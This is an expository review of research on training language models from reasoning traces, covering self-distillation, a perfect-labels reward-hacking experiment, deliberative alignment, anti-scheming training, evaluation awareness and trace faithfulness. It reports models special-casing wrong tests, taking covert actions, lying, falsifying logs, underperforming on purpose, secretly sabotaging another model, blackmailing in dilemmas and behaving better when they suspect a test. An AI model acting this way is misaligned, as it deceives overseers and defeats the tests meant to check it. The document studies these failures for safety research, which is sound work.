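Self-distillation also transferred badly between subjects. Training on chemistry questions raised Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7% with self-distillation and to 68.9% with reinforcement learning. Its average score on biology, materials science, physics and tool use fell by 16.6 points with self-distillation but rose by 1.6 points with reinforcement learning. Self-distillation on three of the other four subjects also lowered performance outside the training subject. When the model was trained on tool use, self-distillation caused no loss elsewhere and reinforcement learning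 caused a small one.

A mathematical argument shows what the teacher would have to do to avoid this. If R is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, an ideal teacher would give each attempt y the probability

p\*(y | x) ∝ p_S(y | x) e^(R(y)/β),

where β sets how far it may depart from the student. If the student is right 20% of the time and β = 1, the ideal teacher is right 40% of the time, and it favours all right attempts by the same factor. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that, for a single problem, distilling from this teacher moves the student in the same direction as reinforcement learning. Real teachers only approximate it. In the Qwen3 models, self-distillation updates matched the direction that would improve held-out problems less well than reinforcement learning updates did, and often pointed away from it. This fits Qiu and Agarwal's finding that the teacher's probabilities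 do not reliably separate right attempts from wrong ones.

### Agents that learn from another model's actions

The case for privileged information is stronger in tasks that the student can hardly do. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, trained agents to plan trips and handle customer requests by calling software tools. Developers often train such agents to imitate a stronger model, but many providers hide their models' reasoning and show only the actions. Penaloza and colleagues therefore used actions as the privileged information. A hint might list the tool calls with their arguments (such as looking up the user "Kevin Lau"), list only the tools' names, or give a summary written by the model in training.

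They combined hints with rewards for completing the task. Their version of self-distillation maximises

average reward − β D(p_S ‖ p_T),

so the student earns reward on its own attempts and pays a penalty for departing from a teacher that has the hint. Their main method, π-Distill, has the teacher write the attempts. It maximises αJ_T + (1 − α)J_S, where J_T rewards the teacher for succeeding while staying close to the student, and J_S trains the student on the teacher's attempts in proportion to their reward. Both use the same parameters, so even with α = 1, when only the teacher trains directly, the student can improve.

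The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B completed without hints, averaged over three runs. The airline tasks did not appear in training.

| Training | Trip planning | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuning on full traces, then reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 29.1 | 8.0 |
| Self-distillation with rewards | 37.5 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
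| π-Distill, α = 0 | 40.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 |
| π-Distill, α = 1 | 44.1 | 29.7 | 9.3 |

Self-distillation beat plain reinforcement learning by 10 points on trip planning, and π-Distill did better than training on the stronger model's full reasoning. The airline results are less certain because there were only 50 tasks and the scores varied a lot between runs. On seven sets of search tasks that were very different from the training tasks, self-distillation with this model also beat training on full traces. With the 4-billion-parameter model, self-distillation made performance worse, and training on full traces did best.

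I think this is the best evidence that a student can learn from information it never reads. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes, and a model that completes 3.4% of retail tasks has few. Hints let the teacher produce more successes, and the rewards measure whether following the teacher works. A teacher with hints from unrelated tasks would be a useful further control, given what unrelated solutions did in mathematics.

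Some hints initially lowered the teacher's score on trip planning, and the teacher had to learn to use them. For π-Distill, hints that greatly changed the teacher's behaviour were usually harder for the student to learn from. For self-distillation, the amount of information in a hint mattered more. Full tool calls were the best hints for both Qwen3 models on trip planning, but the worst for the larger model on retail tasks.

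### How much to show the teacher

In mathematics, less detail sometimes works better. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, replaced full solutions averaging 657 tokens with much shorter hints. A hint could name a strategy, frame the problem without choosing a method, or just give its category. These are average accuracies in per cent on three competitions with reasoning on for the teacher and off for the student in training, taking each run's best result on each competition:

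| Model | Full solution | Strategy | Framing | Category | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 43.9 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| 4B | 63.4 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| 8B | 66.7 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.8 |

The best short hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 in the 8-billion one, but not in the smallest model. Picking the best result for each competition inflates all the scores, so Tian and colleagues also repeated the main comparisons three times and averaged over all checkpoints. Framing and category hints still did better in every run of the two larger models, by about 1.0 and 0.5 points on average.

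Tian and colleagues suggest that a full solution ties the teacher to one derivation, while a smaller model may need that derivation because it can't reconstruct it from a hint. The full solution changed the teacher's initial probabilities the most at every model size, so a larger change did not mean better teaching. A category hint averages 18 tokens and contains almost no information about how to solve the problem, so we would also expect it to succeed if most of the gain came from the teacher's mode.

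The hint can also come from the student's own attempts. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Tan and Hong (2026) have a model attempt each problem several times. The teacher reads the shortest correct attempt and scores the opening of the longest wrong one. This adds a loss to ordinary reinforcement learning, with weight 4λp(1 − p), where p is the share of correct attempts and λ is the maximum weight. The weight is largest when half the attempts succeed, about a third as large when 90% do, and zero when they all succeed or all fail.

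Self-distillation with the model's own correct attempts beat reinforcement learning alone for all three model sizes on all three competitions. At 8 billion parameters, it averaged 65.6%, compared with 64.0% for reinforcement learning and 64.8% for self-distillation with outside solutions. The smaller models did better overall with outside solutions, perhaps because their own correct attempts were less reliable as guidance.

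## Correct answers with cheating on the mind: the perfect-labels experiment

In self-distillation, text in the teacher's prompt can change a student that never reads it, even if the text isn't a helpful hint. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) had a model write programs with an instruction that encouraged cheating. They threw away every program that cheated, then trained the model on the rest without the instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than it had before training.

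Reward hacking increased in this experiment even though training used only honest programs, so something other than the final answers must have caused the increase. The usual explanation for reward hacking is that flawed scoring rewarded similar hacks during training, but if that were the only cause, perfect scoring would have prevented it.

### Training on honest programs only

Each coding problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong. For example, one problem asks for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but one of its tests gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct program returns 0 and fails this test, while a hack passes it by treating that input as a special case and returning 20.

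The experiment had three steps.

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a reasoning trace and a program for each problem. A system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case wrong ones, or it would get no reward.
2. A language model judged the programs, and the researchers discarded the hacks.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining traces and programs, with the system prompt removed.

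They call this re-contextualisation because the model writes text in one context and learns from it in another. Under the system prompt, 28% of the programs were hacks. The researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem and kept one honest attempt if there was one, which left 146 examples.

They also trained models with the system prompt kept, and models on hacks alone:

| Programs in the training data | System prompt during training | Hacking on new problems |
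|---|---|---|
| Honest only | Kept | Less than before training |
| Honest only | Removed | Significantly more than before training |
| Hacks only | Kept | Slightly more than with honest programs and the prompt removed |
| Hacks only | Removed | The most |

Training on honest programs could produce nearly as much hacking as training on hacks. But this comparison understates the effect of the hacks, because the model trained on them was given a prompt that asked for them. It could learn to hack when told to, rather than in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that models trained on hacks learn to hack less if the training prompt requests hacking. With the prompt removed in both cases, hacks taught more hacking than honest programs did, so the answers still mattered.

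Mistakes in the filtering are an unlikely cause. The judge missed two or three hacks, but the researchers found and removed them when they checked the data by hand. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task that needed no judge, where the model reasoned and then chose between an honest program and a hack.

### What the traces contained

The honest programs often followed reasoning about the tests. Of the 146 traces, half (about 73) mentioned the tests, 32% (about 47) stated an intention to pass them, and 20% (about 29) identified one of them as wrong.

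In the problem about the smallest of three numbers, the model first plans to use Python's built-in `min` function. It then identifies the expected output of 20 as wrong, because the minimum is 0. It considers adding a condition to get around the wrong test, but decides to implement the correct logic first. The program contains only that logic.

Another trace is more suspicious. The task is to write a program that returns the largest of three numbers. The trace mentions a test that expects 10 even though one of the numbers is 30, and describes a plan to pass it by returning the first number in certain cases. The model then writes a correct program without the planned special case.

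Most traces were less suspicious than these. Azarbal and colleagues drew ten at random and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. If the traces caused the increase, a minority of them may have caused most of it.

### How removing a prompt changes the lesson

Fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to produce tokens it gives a low probability, and the prompt affects which tokens those are. Suppose that GPT-4o-mini starts a sentence about passing the tests with a probability of 30% when the system prompt tells it to pass them, but only 5% otherwise. The loss for starting that sentence is −ln 0.30 = 1.2 with the prompt and −ln 0.05 = 3.0 without it. If the correct program has a probability of 95% once the trace has set out the logic, its loss is only 0.05. With the prompt removed, fine-tuning would then mostly teach the model to think about tests.

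A model that has learned this will reason about tests more often on new problems, and some of that reasoning may lead to hacks. The honest endings in the training data discourage hacking, but their effect may be small if the model was already likely to produce them.

Other work on prompts fits this account. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that a training prompt asking for a trait narrows the gap between what the model would do anyway and what the examples show, so training puts less pressure on the model to acquire the trait in general. Removing such a prompt should have the opposite effect. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that unwanted behaviour under certain prompts increased as the training text became less likely under the model being trained.

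The account also predicts that the same data should have a different effect on a model that hacks often. If a model writes the honest program only 20% of the time, that program has a loss of 1.6 instead of 0.05, so training on it would change the model much more. Thoughts about tests would have a lower loss for such a model.

### Hidden signals and other base models

The traces may also have carried information that no reader could see. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's text that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard example, in which a teacher told to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too. By analogy, text that GPT-4o-mini wrote when prompted to pass the tests might contain statistical patterns caused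 by that prompt, even where the reasoning looks innocent.

The paper's title attributes the effect to fine-tuning with LoRA's small added matrices. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so it is unclear whether that explanation applies to GPT-4o-mini.

Azarbal and colleagues expected hidden signals to have little effect on a student with a different base model, so they trained three other OpenAI models on the honest programs and traces from GPT-4o-mini.

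| Model trained without the system prompt | Hacking compared with before training | Hacking compared with training that kept the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Lower | Higher |
| GPT-4.1 | Lower | Higher |

The researchers concluded that the effect is not purely subliminal. But it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the text, so hidden signals in the text may have added to the effect there.

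The two GPT-4.1 models hacked at high rates before training, so honest programs were more surprising to them, while thinking about tests was presumably familiar. The account based on surprising tokens therefore predicts that they would improve, as they did.

The last column is weaker evidence about the traces than it seems, because both kinds of training used the same traces and programs and differed only in the prompt. If the model is told to hack but every example is honest, it practises resisting the instruction, and may hack less for that reason even if the traces do no harm without the prompt.

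Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, describe how a model trained under any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, may show what it learned mainly when that prompt is present. Training with and without the system prompt could therefore give different results on ordinary problems even if the prompt's meaning had no effect.

Neither point explains why training on honest programs made hacking more common than it was before training. Something in the training text must have made hacking more likely. The increase in GPT-4o is the most informative result, because GPT-4o did not write the text and hidden signals are less likely to have affected it. A model from another company would have been a cleaner test, since OpenAI's models may have more in common than their names suggest.

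### Which problems survived the filter

Filtering out hacks may have changed the set of problems as well as the answers. If some problems have an obvious hack and others don't, the filter would mostly remove the ones that do. On the remaining problems, a model instructed to pass the tests may talk about passing them and then write an honest program, because no hack is obvious. Talking about tests would then be the closest the model comes to hacking on these problems, and training would reinforce it.

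Sampling ten attempts at each problem limits this effect. If the model hacks a problem 28% of the time, the chance that all ten attempts are hacks is about three in a million. Even at a hack rate of 90%, the problem has a 65% chance of staying in the data. The filter therefore removed only problems that the model hacked nearly every time. Selection could still have contributed, but it probably doesn't explain most of the increase.

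### Whether training reinforces reasons or outputs

Turner sees the result as support for a broader view of training, in which a reward both selects good outcomes and strengthens the computations that led to them. A model that does the right thing for a bad reason can therefore become more likely to act on that reason later.

Training on a successful attempt makes its written reasoning more likely, almost by definition in this experiment, because the trace was part of the target text. But it doesn't necessarily strengthen the hidden computation that produced the text. Training changes the parameters in whatever way most easily makes the tokens more likely, and that may involve a different computation.

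The experiment supports only the claim about written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini wrote its traces while following an instruction that was absent during training, so the computation that produced them could not have been repeated in full during training. GPT-4o did not write the traces, yet it also hacked more after learning from them. In both models, training reinforced "reasons" that were written text, and in that sense they were outputs too.

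This result is still important for developers who check only final answers. The right behaviour was clear here, unlike in Lampinen and colleagues' ambiguous task. The training and test problems came from the same distribution, and every training example ended in an honest program. The model learned the thoughts about hacking even though they did not help it get any of those programs right.

The result does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning with a perfect scorer, which penalises hacks instead of discarding them. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. It plans to pass the tests in 8 of them, and 4 of those 8 end in hacks. The other 12 attempts are all honest. If honest programs earn 1 and hacks earn 0, each honest attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and each hack −1.73. The attempts that planned to pass the tests then average −0.58 and the others +0.58, so training discourages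 the planning. Azarbal and colleagues' experiment would have removed the four hacks from the data, and with them the evidence that such plans are risky.

Azarbal and colleagues think that re-contextualisation is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. They worry that any training procedure that makes a model think more about hacking might make it hack more, however well the scoring detects hacks. Training on harmless mathematics can weaken refusals in a similar way.

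### The missing comparisons

All of this evidence comes from 146 examples and one type of coding task, apart from its multiple-choice variant. The amount of training may also matter. Ren and colleagues' models got worse at coding before they got better, and a model trained for longer on honest programs might also end up hacking less than it did at first.

The most useful addition would be a model trained on the same programs without their traces. If hacking still increased, the programs themselves would have to carry a signal. If the increase disappeared, the traces would be responsible, though not necessarily because of what they say. To test whether their content matters, another model could rewrite each trace to reach the same program without any thought of passing tests. Rewriting should also remove most of any hidden signals in the original wording, so it would help to have a third set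 of traces that keeps the thoughts about tests in new words.

In later work, stricter filtering of suspicious reasoning reduced the unwanted behaviour but did not eliminate it. This is consistent with a mixture of causes, although a filter can also miss reasoning that is less obviously suspicious.

Dubiński and colleagues come closest to an answer-only comparison, though in a rather different setting. They had Qwen3-32B reason about trivia questions and then give wrong answers on purpose, under a system prompt that presented this as a game. They trained copies of another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 6,000 of these responses, keeping the system prompt. Some copies learned from the full traces and answers, and others from the answers alone. They then tested for broader misalignment by asking the models open questions unrelated to trivia, with reasoning turned off.

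| Training data | Misaligned answers under the training prompt (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers written without reasoning | 18.4 |
| Answers written after reasoning, trace removed | 6.3 |
| Answers written after reasoning, trace included | 3.1 |

Including the traces halved the rate. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the traces provided a harmless reason for the wrong answers, which was that the user wanted them. This would be the reverse of the perfect-labels experiment, where dubious reasons accompanied good programs. If so, developers could also use traces written to teach good conduct.

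However, the traces account for only 3 of the 15 points between the first and last rows. The other 12 came from answers whose traces had been stripped out. Dubiński and colleagues think the empty markers left in place of the trace may have helped. The answers may also have differed, because Qwen wrote them after reasoning. The experiment shows that a trace can change what a fixed answer teaches, but the change here was small. The experiment also didn't involve honest answers or a removed prompt.

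### Reversing the change of prompt

If removing a prompt that encourages hacking makes honest programs harmful to train on, the reverse change might make training safer. Azarbal and colleagues later developed this idea to remedy models that game their instructions. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model writes responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. The careful reasoning is surprising under the second prompt, so the model learns to behave well even when its instructions permit misbehaviour.

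Inoculation prompting uses a similar idea when the training data already contain bad behaviour. Developers start each example with a prompt that asks for the behaviour, then drop the prompt after training. In Wichers and colleagues' coding experiments, four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse than instructions that encouraged it.

The bad behaviour can return when the model is given the training prompt again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that gave it Adolf Hitler's persona, under a prompt to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. Most of the trained models rarely or never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training prompt. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, sometimes triggered the persona.

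The timing of inoculation also seems to matter. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which inoculation reduced broad misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model wrote its attempts and trained on them under the same prompt. Rewriting the prompts after the attempts were finished, then fine-tuning on the result, did not prevent misalignment.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the prompt with a new token to try to stop users from restoring it. They trained the token to stand for the unwanted behaviour, then removed it from the finished model. On a set of reward hacks, a Qwen model with no inoculation scored 78 out of 100 for gaming a metric. An English prompt combined with clean examples lowered the score to 17, and the new token lowered it to 15. When the researchers typed the English prompt back in, 14.7% of answers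 to general questions were misaligned for the model trained with that prompt, compared with 1.6% for the model trained with the token and 12.0% for the original model. The method failed on flattery and harassment, and Africa and Holmes conclude that even where it works, it hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

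## Training models to reason from written rules: effects on safety and honesty

In the perfect-labels experiment, researchers generated training data with a prompt that encouraged cheating, then removed the prompt before training, but the data still carried its influence to the model. Developers can use the same technique to encourage good conduct. They have a model reason under a prompt that states rules of good conduct, then train it on the results without the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, introduced this method, which OpenAI used for its o-series of reasoning models.

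Earlier methods used written safety rules only to decide which responses were good. The model never read the rules and had to infer them from many labelled examples. Guan and colleagues wanted the model to learn the text of the rules and how to apply them to a new request.

### Removing the policy from the prompt

Deliberative alignment has five steps.

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
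2. They give it safety-related requests along with the relevant part of the policy, and it writes traces and responses that refer to that policy.
3. A reward model that can read the policy scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
4. They remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining traces and responses.
5. They continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

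Step 4 supervises the trace as well as the response. The prompt no longer contains the policy, so sentences that quote it should be among the hardest in the data for the model to predict, and fine-tuning should mostly teach the model to recall the policy. In step 5, the judge scores the responses, as BlueDot explains in a guide to the method. Developers avoid rewarding the trace because that could teach a model to write whatever reasoning the judge scores highly.

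In one example, a user asks o1 for an untraceable way to pay on a pornographic website. The request is in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, checks the policy on helping people break the law, and decides to refuse.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless requests. It also reports that o1 generalised well to unfamiliar safety situations. But besides its safety training, o1 also differs from those models in that it reasons before answering. This could help it recognise a harmful request written in cipher even if it had never trained on a policy, so the comparison cannot show what the supervised traces contributed.

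These tests also measured compliance with a content policy, not honesty. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the method could prevent deception only as far as the written rules forbid it. He also notes that people had designed the jailbreaks to work on models without this kind of training.

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* comes closer to isolating the effect of the traces. This 2025 study fine-tuned Mixtral, which had no safety training, and Qwen 2.5, which already had some. One version of each model learned from traces that applied written policies, and another from safe responses without traces. Training on the traces led to better generalisation and more resistance to jailbreaks, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the responses without traces came from an existing dataset, so the two versions also learned from different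 answers.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces about safety does not always make models safe. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compares several sets of long safety traces. Fine-tuning on one of them, STAR-1, made models substantially safer, but two others had little effect or made models less safe. Fine-tuning also often lowered scores in science and mathematics. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that a model can learn the reasoning patterns it is trained on and still keep unsafe behaviour from its base model.

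### Training against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, applied the method to scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Current models rarely pursue such plans consistently, so the researchers measured a simpler behaviour, covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

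The researchers started from the released versions of o3 and o4-mini, which had already been through alignment training. The new rules forbade covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to report violations. If it could not follow the rules, it had to refuse and say so. Appeals to the greater good could not override the rules.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described the training in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* Each of the main training environments gave the model a task and a rule, and the model could finish the task only by secretly breaking the rule. The right response was to decline openly. Since a model could succeed by refusing everything, the researchers added nearly identical environments in which it could resolve the conflict honestly. For fine-tuning, they kept only attempts in which the model acted well and reasoned from the rules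 in its trace, and they then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the actions.

The tests covered many more kinds of misconduct, including sabotage, deliberate underperformance and misreporting. Different researchers built the 26 evaluations, which contained more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In separate conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. A typical case is a model claiming to have improved a user's code when it has not.

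Both kinds of test directly measure one part of honesty, which is whether a model conceals or misstates what it did. OpenAI warns that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, and does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. However, the training removed only about half of the deception in the conversations, which are closer to everyday use.

The researchers' method of counting covert actions could exaggerate the larger reduction. To exclude accidents, they counted a suspected case only if its trace showed a clear intention to deceive. But fine-tuning had also changed what the models wrote in their traces, so if a model continued to act covertly without writing down its intention, those actions would not be counted. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double all the figures. If the figures before and after training doubled equally, the reduction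 would still be thirtyfold.

### What the model learned from the rules

The researchers introduced the traces, the rules, the new environments and the reward together, so the main results do not show which of them produced the gain. The new examples probably did not work just by covering the test situations, since they dealt with only one narrow kind of covert action. To isolate the effect of the traces, one would compare this model with another trained on the same environments and actions without the reasoning.

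A model trained to reason from written rules may behave well even when it doesn't cite them. Hobbhahn reports that one trained model cited the rules in 81.5% of cases and acted covertly in 0.3%. If both figures come from the same tests, the model acted covertly in at most 1.6% of the cases without a citation (0.3 / 18.5, which assumes that every covert action occurred in those cases). The overall rate before training was 8.9%. Training therefore seems to have improved conduct even when the trace didn't mention the rules, unless the model left them out mainly when it had little incentive to deceive.

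The improvement also persisted after the researchers trained this model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using more than 100 times the computation of the anti-scheming training. Citations fell to 65.8%, but covert actions rose only to 0.8%. In some of the new failures, the model wrote that acting covertly was bad but that finishing the task mattered more.

Other failures show that a model can cite a rule and still break it. Sometimes the model cited the rule against lying and then lied. In rare cases it misquoted that rule as an instruction to lie and followed the misquoted version.

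The researchers also tested whether the training could remove a hidden goal. They trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, then gave it the usual anti-scheming training. It attempted sabotage much less often, and when it did, it tended to do so openly. In some runs it announced the sabotage beforehand and sent emails about it afterwards. In those runs the model had become more honest without giving up the harmful goal. The researchers still found situations in which it sabotaged GPT-5 covertly.

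### Recognising a test

A model can pass a test of honesty by being honest in general, or only when it thinks someone is testing it. Both policies produce the same behaviour in every test the model recognises. This resembles the ambiguous task with coloured shapes, in which several rules earned the same reward and explanations determined which one the agents learned.

Hobbhahn reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the models' recognition of tests increased during the training, even though the supervised traces gave the rules as the reason for behaving well and the researchers had removed traces that mentioned being in a test. The rate roughly doubled for o3 and reached about 5% in both models. This measure is conservative. It counts only traces that clearly describe the situation as a test of alignment or honesty, so a remark that it "might be a simulation" does not count.

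The researchers tested whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour by editing its reasoning traces and letting it continue from there. When they removed statements about being in a test, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such statements into traces that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. So the model takes fewer covert actions partly because it treats the situation as a test. The edits may understate this effect, because deleting the statements does not necessarily stop the model from doing so.

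The increase in how often o3 said it was being tested cannot explain most of the improvement. Such statements rose by about three percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6 points. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in every additional case where it said this, about ten points of the fall would remain unexplained. But this calculation does not account for cases where the model recognises a test without writing it down. OpenAI suggests that recognising tests may be one reason why deception fell less in realistic conversations.

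Models also learn to recognise tests without any safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the share of alignment tests o3 explicitly recognised rose from 2% to 20.6% during the reinforcement learning that gave it its general abilities. This training included no alignment environments. The paper uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario. The table compares a late checkpoint from before alignment training with the released o3, which had not yet had anti-scheming training.

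| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint (%) | Metagaming, released o3 (%) | Misconduct, late checkpoint (%) | Misconduct, released o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1 | 58.3 | – | – |

The apparent success in the first row may mean that the model stopped thinking about graders, or only that it stopped writing about them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still trying to determine which. The other rows show that ordinary alignment training does not reliably remove reasoning about graders, and that misconduct can increase along with that reasoning.

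Researchers can get around the limits of written traces by changing a model's internal activity. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This supports the edited-trace result, which came from another company's model. Test recognition has also persisted in newer models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its studies and assessments, reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had seen as of May 2026.

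### Beliefs about what the grader rewards

A model that recognises tests might be honest because it values honesty or because it expects a reward for it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate these motives by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model that reads them there may suspect a test.

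They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late checkpoint from o3's reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two checkpoints.

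The result suggests a limit to anti-scheming training, though it doesn't show that the training failed, because neither checkpoint had been through safety training. Both the filter and the reward favour honest actions, and a model that only optimises for its grader's approval can learn to take them. Højmark and colleagues cite the 2025 study as preliminary evidence for this concern, because alignment training in that study generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Repeating their document experiment before and after anti-scheming training would show whether the training makes honesty less dependent on reward.

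### Good examples with and without reasons

Anthropic has compared training on good conduct with training on the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues used fictional dilemmas that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and averaged the rate of misconduct over the three tests:

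| Additional training data | Tokens (millions) | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with more ethical reasoning | about 30 | 3 |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 | 1 |

The assistant resisted the temptation in all the training data on similar dilemmas. To get more ethical reasoning, the researchers had the model write its responses under an extra prompt, then removed that prompt before training. The best prompt asked for careful thought, openness and respect for rules, the opposite of the prompt in the perfect-labels experiment. Results were similar when each dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

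This is good evidence that the reasons given for a good action can matter a lot. But the extra prompt may have changed the actions as well as the reasons. In one sample response written with that prompt, the assistant plans to document the problem and look for a proper channel to raise it. In a sample written without it, the assistant mainly refuses to take part in sabotage, though it also gives a short ethical reason. The model trained with more reasoning may therefore have learned partly from better actions. A cleaner test would keep each action fixed and change only the reasons.

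Kutasov and colleagues turned off Claude's extended thinking in these datasets, and used "reasoning" to mean the explanation that a user can read. The experiment shows that supervising these explanations can change behaviour, but supervising hidden traces might have a different effect.

The advice data worked with far fewer tokens, even though it looks quite different from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one conversation, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, explains the risks on both sides, and suggests ways to speed up decisions while keeping people in control.

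To create this data, the researchers had Claude write a response under a prompt based on Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Another copy of Claude then rewrote the response to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training, so the topic and the original prompt were not enough. Rewriting may have helped by adding policy content, better reasons or better advice. These are hard to separate because the reasoning is much of the answer in an advice conversation.

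Test recognition is less likely to explain the advice result than the others. A model trained on thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests could learn to spot them, but the advice conversations contain no similar traps for the AI. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, whereas training directly on such dilemmas had not improved results on held-out measures of this kind. None of the three main tests measures honesty directly, although framing someone for a crime, which one of them covers, would involve deceit.

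### Teaching the rules through documents

If policy content explains some of these gains, a model might benefit from reading about the rules without seeing examples of itself applying them. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training a base model on invented articles about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and then on a general set of conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behaviour.

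This training did not require the model to write a trace for any task, so trace supervision in the usual sense cannot explain the gain. But the documents did contain reasons, and many of the stories described a character's thoughts while making a decision. The experiment therefore separates the effect of reasons from that of demonstrations better than from that of policy content.

OpenAI got a more negative result with similar training. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about aligned AI improved behaviour in situations close to those in the documents. On more distant chat tests, documents about misaligned AI raised scores about as much as documents about aligned AI, so the gain came from something other than the documents' message. Neither kind of document made a difference on tests of AI agents. Anthropic's tests also involved agents, but the two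 companies used different models and documents, and it isn't yet clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

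## Training stated reasoning to match what drives the answer

A model that cites a rule and then behaves well may have behaved well for some other reason. Reading the trace alone can't settle this, so researchers test whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the answer. They either add something to the prompt that influences the answer and check whether it appears in the trace, or alter the trace and check whether the answer changes.

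### Planting a hint and cutting the trace

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) asks models the same multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D without the hint, but switched to C when invented metadata in the prompt pointed to C. Its trace never mentioned the metadata. The prompts were otherwise the same, so unless the switch was chance, the metadata caused it and the trace omitted that cause.

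The hint test can give good evidence that a trace is unfaithful but weaker evidence that one is faithful, because it covers only the cause that the researchers planted. A model that mentions the metadata may still leave out other influences on its answer. The test also can't be applied when the hint agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway.

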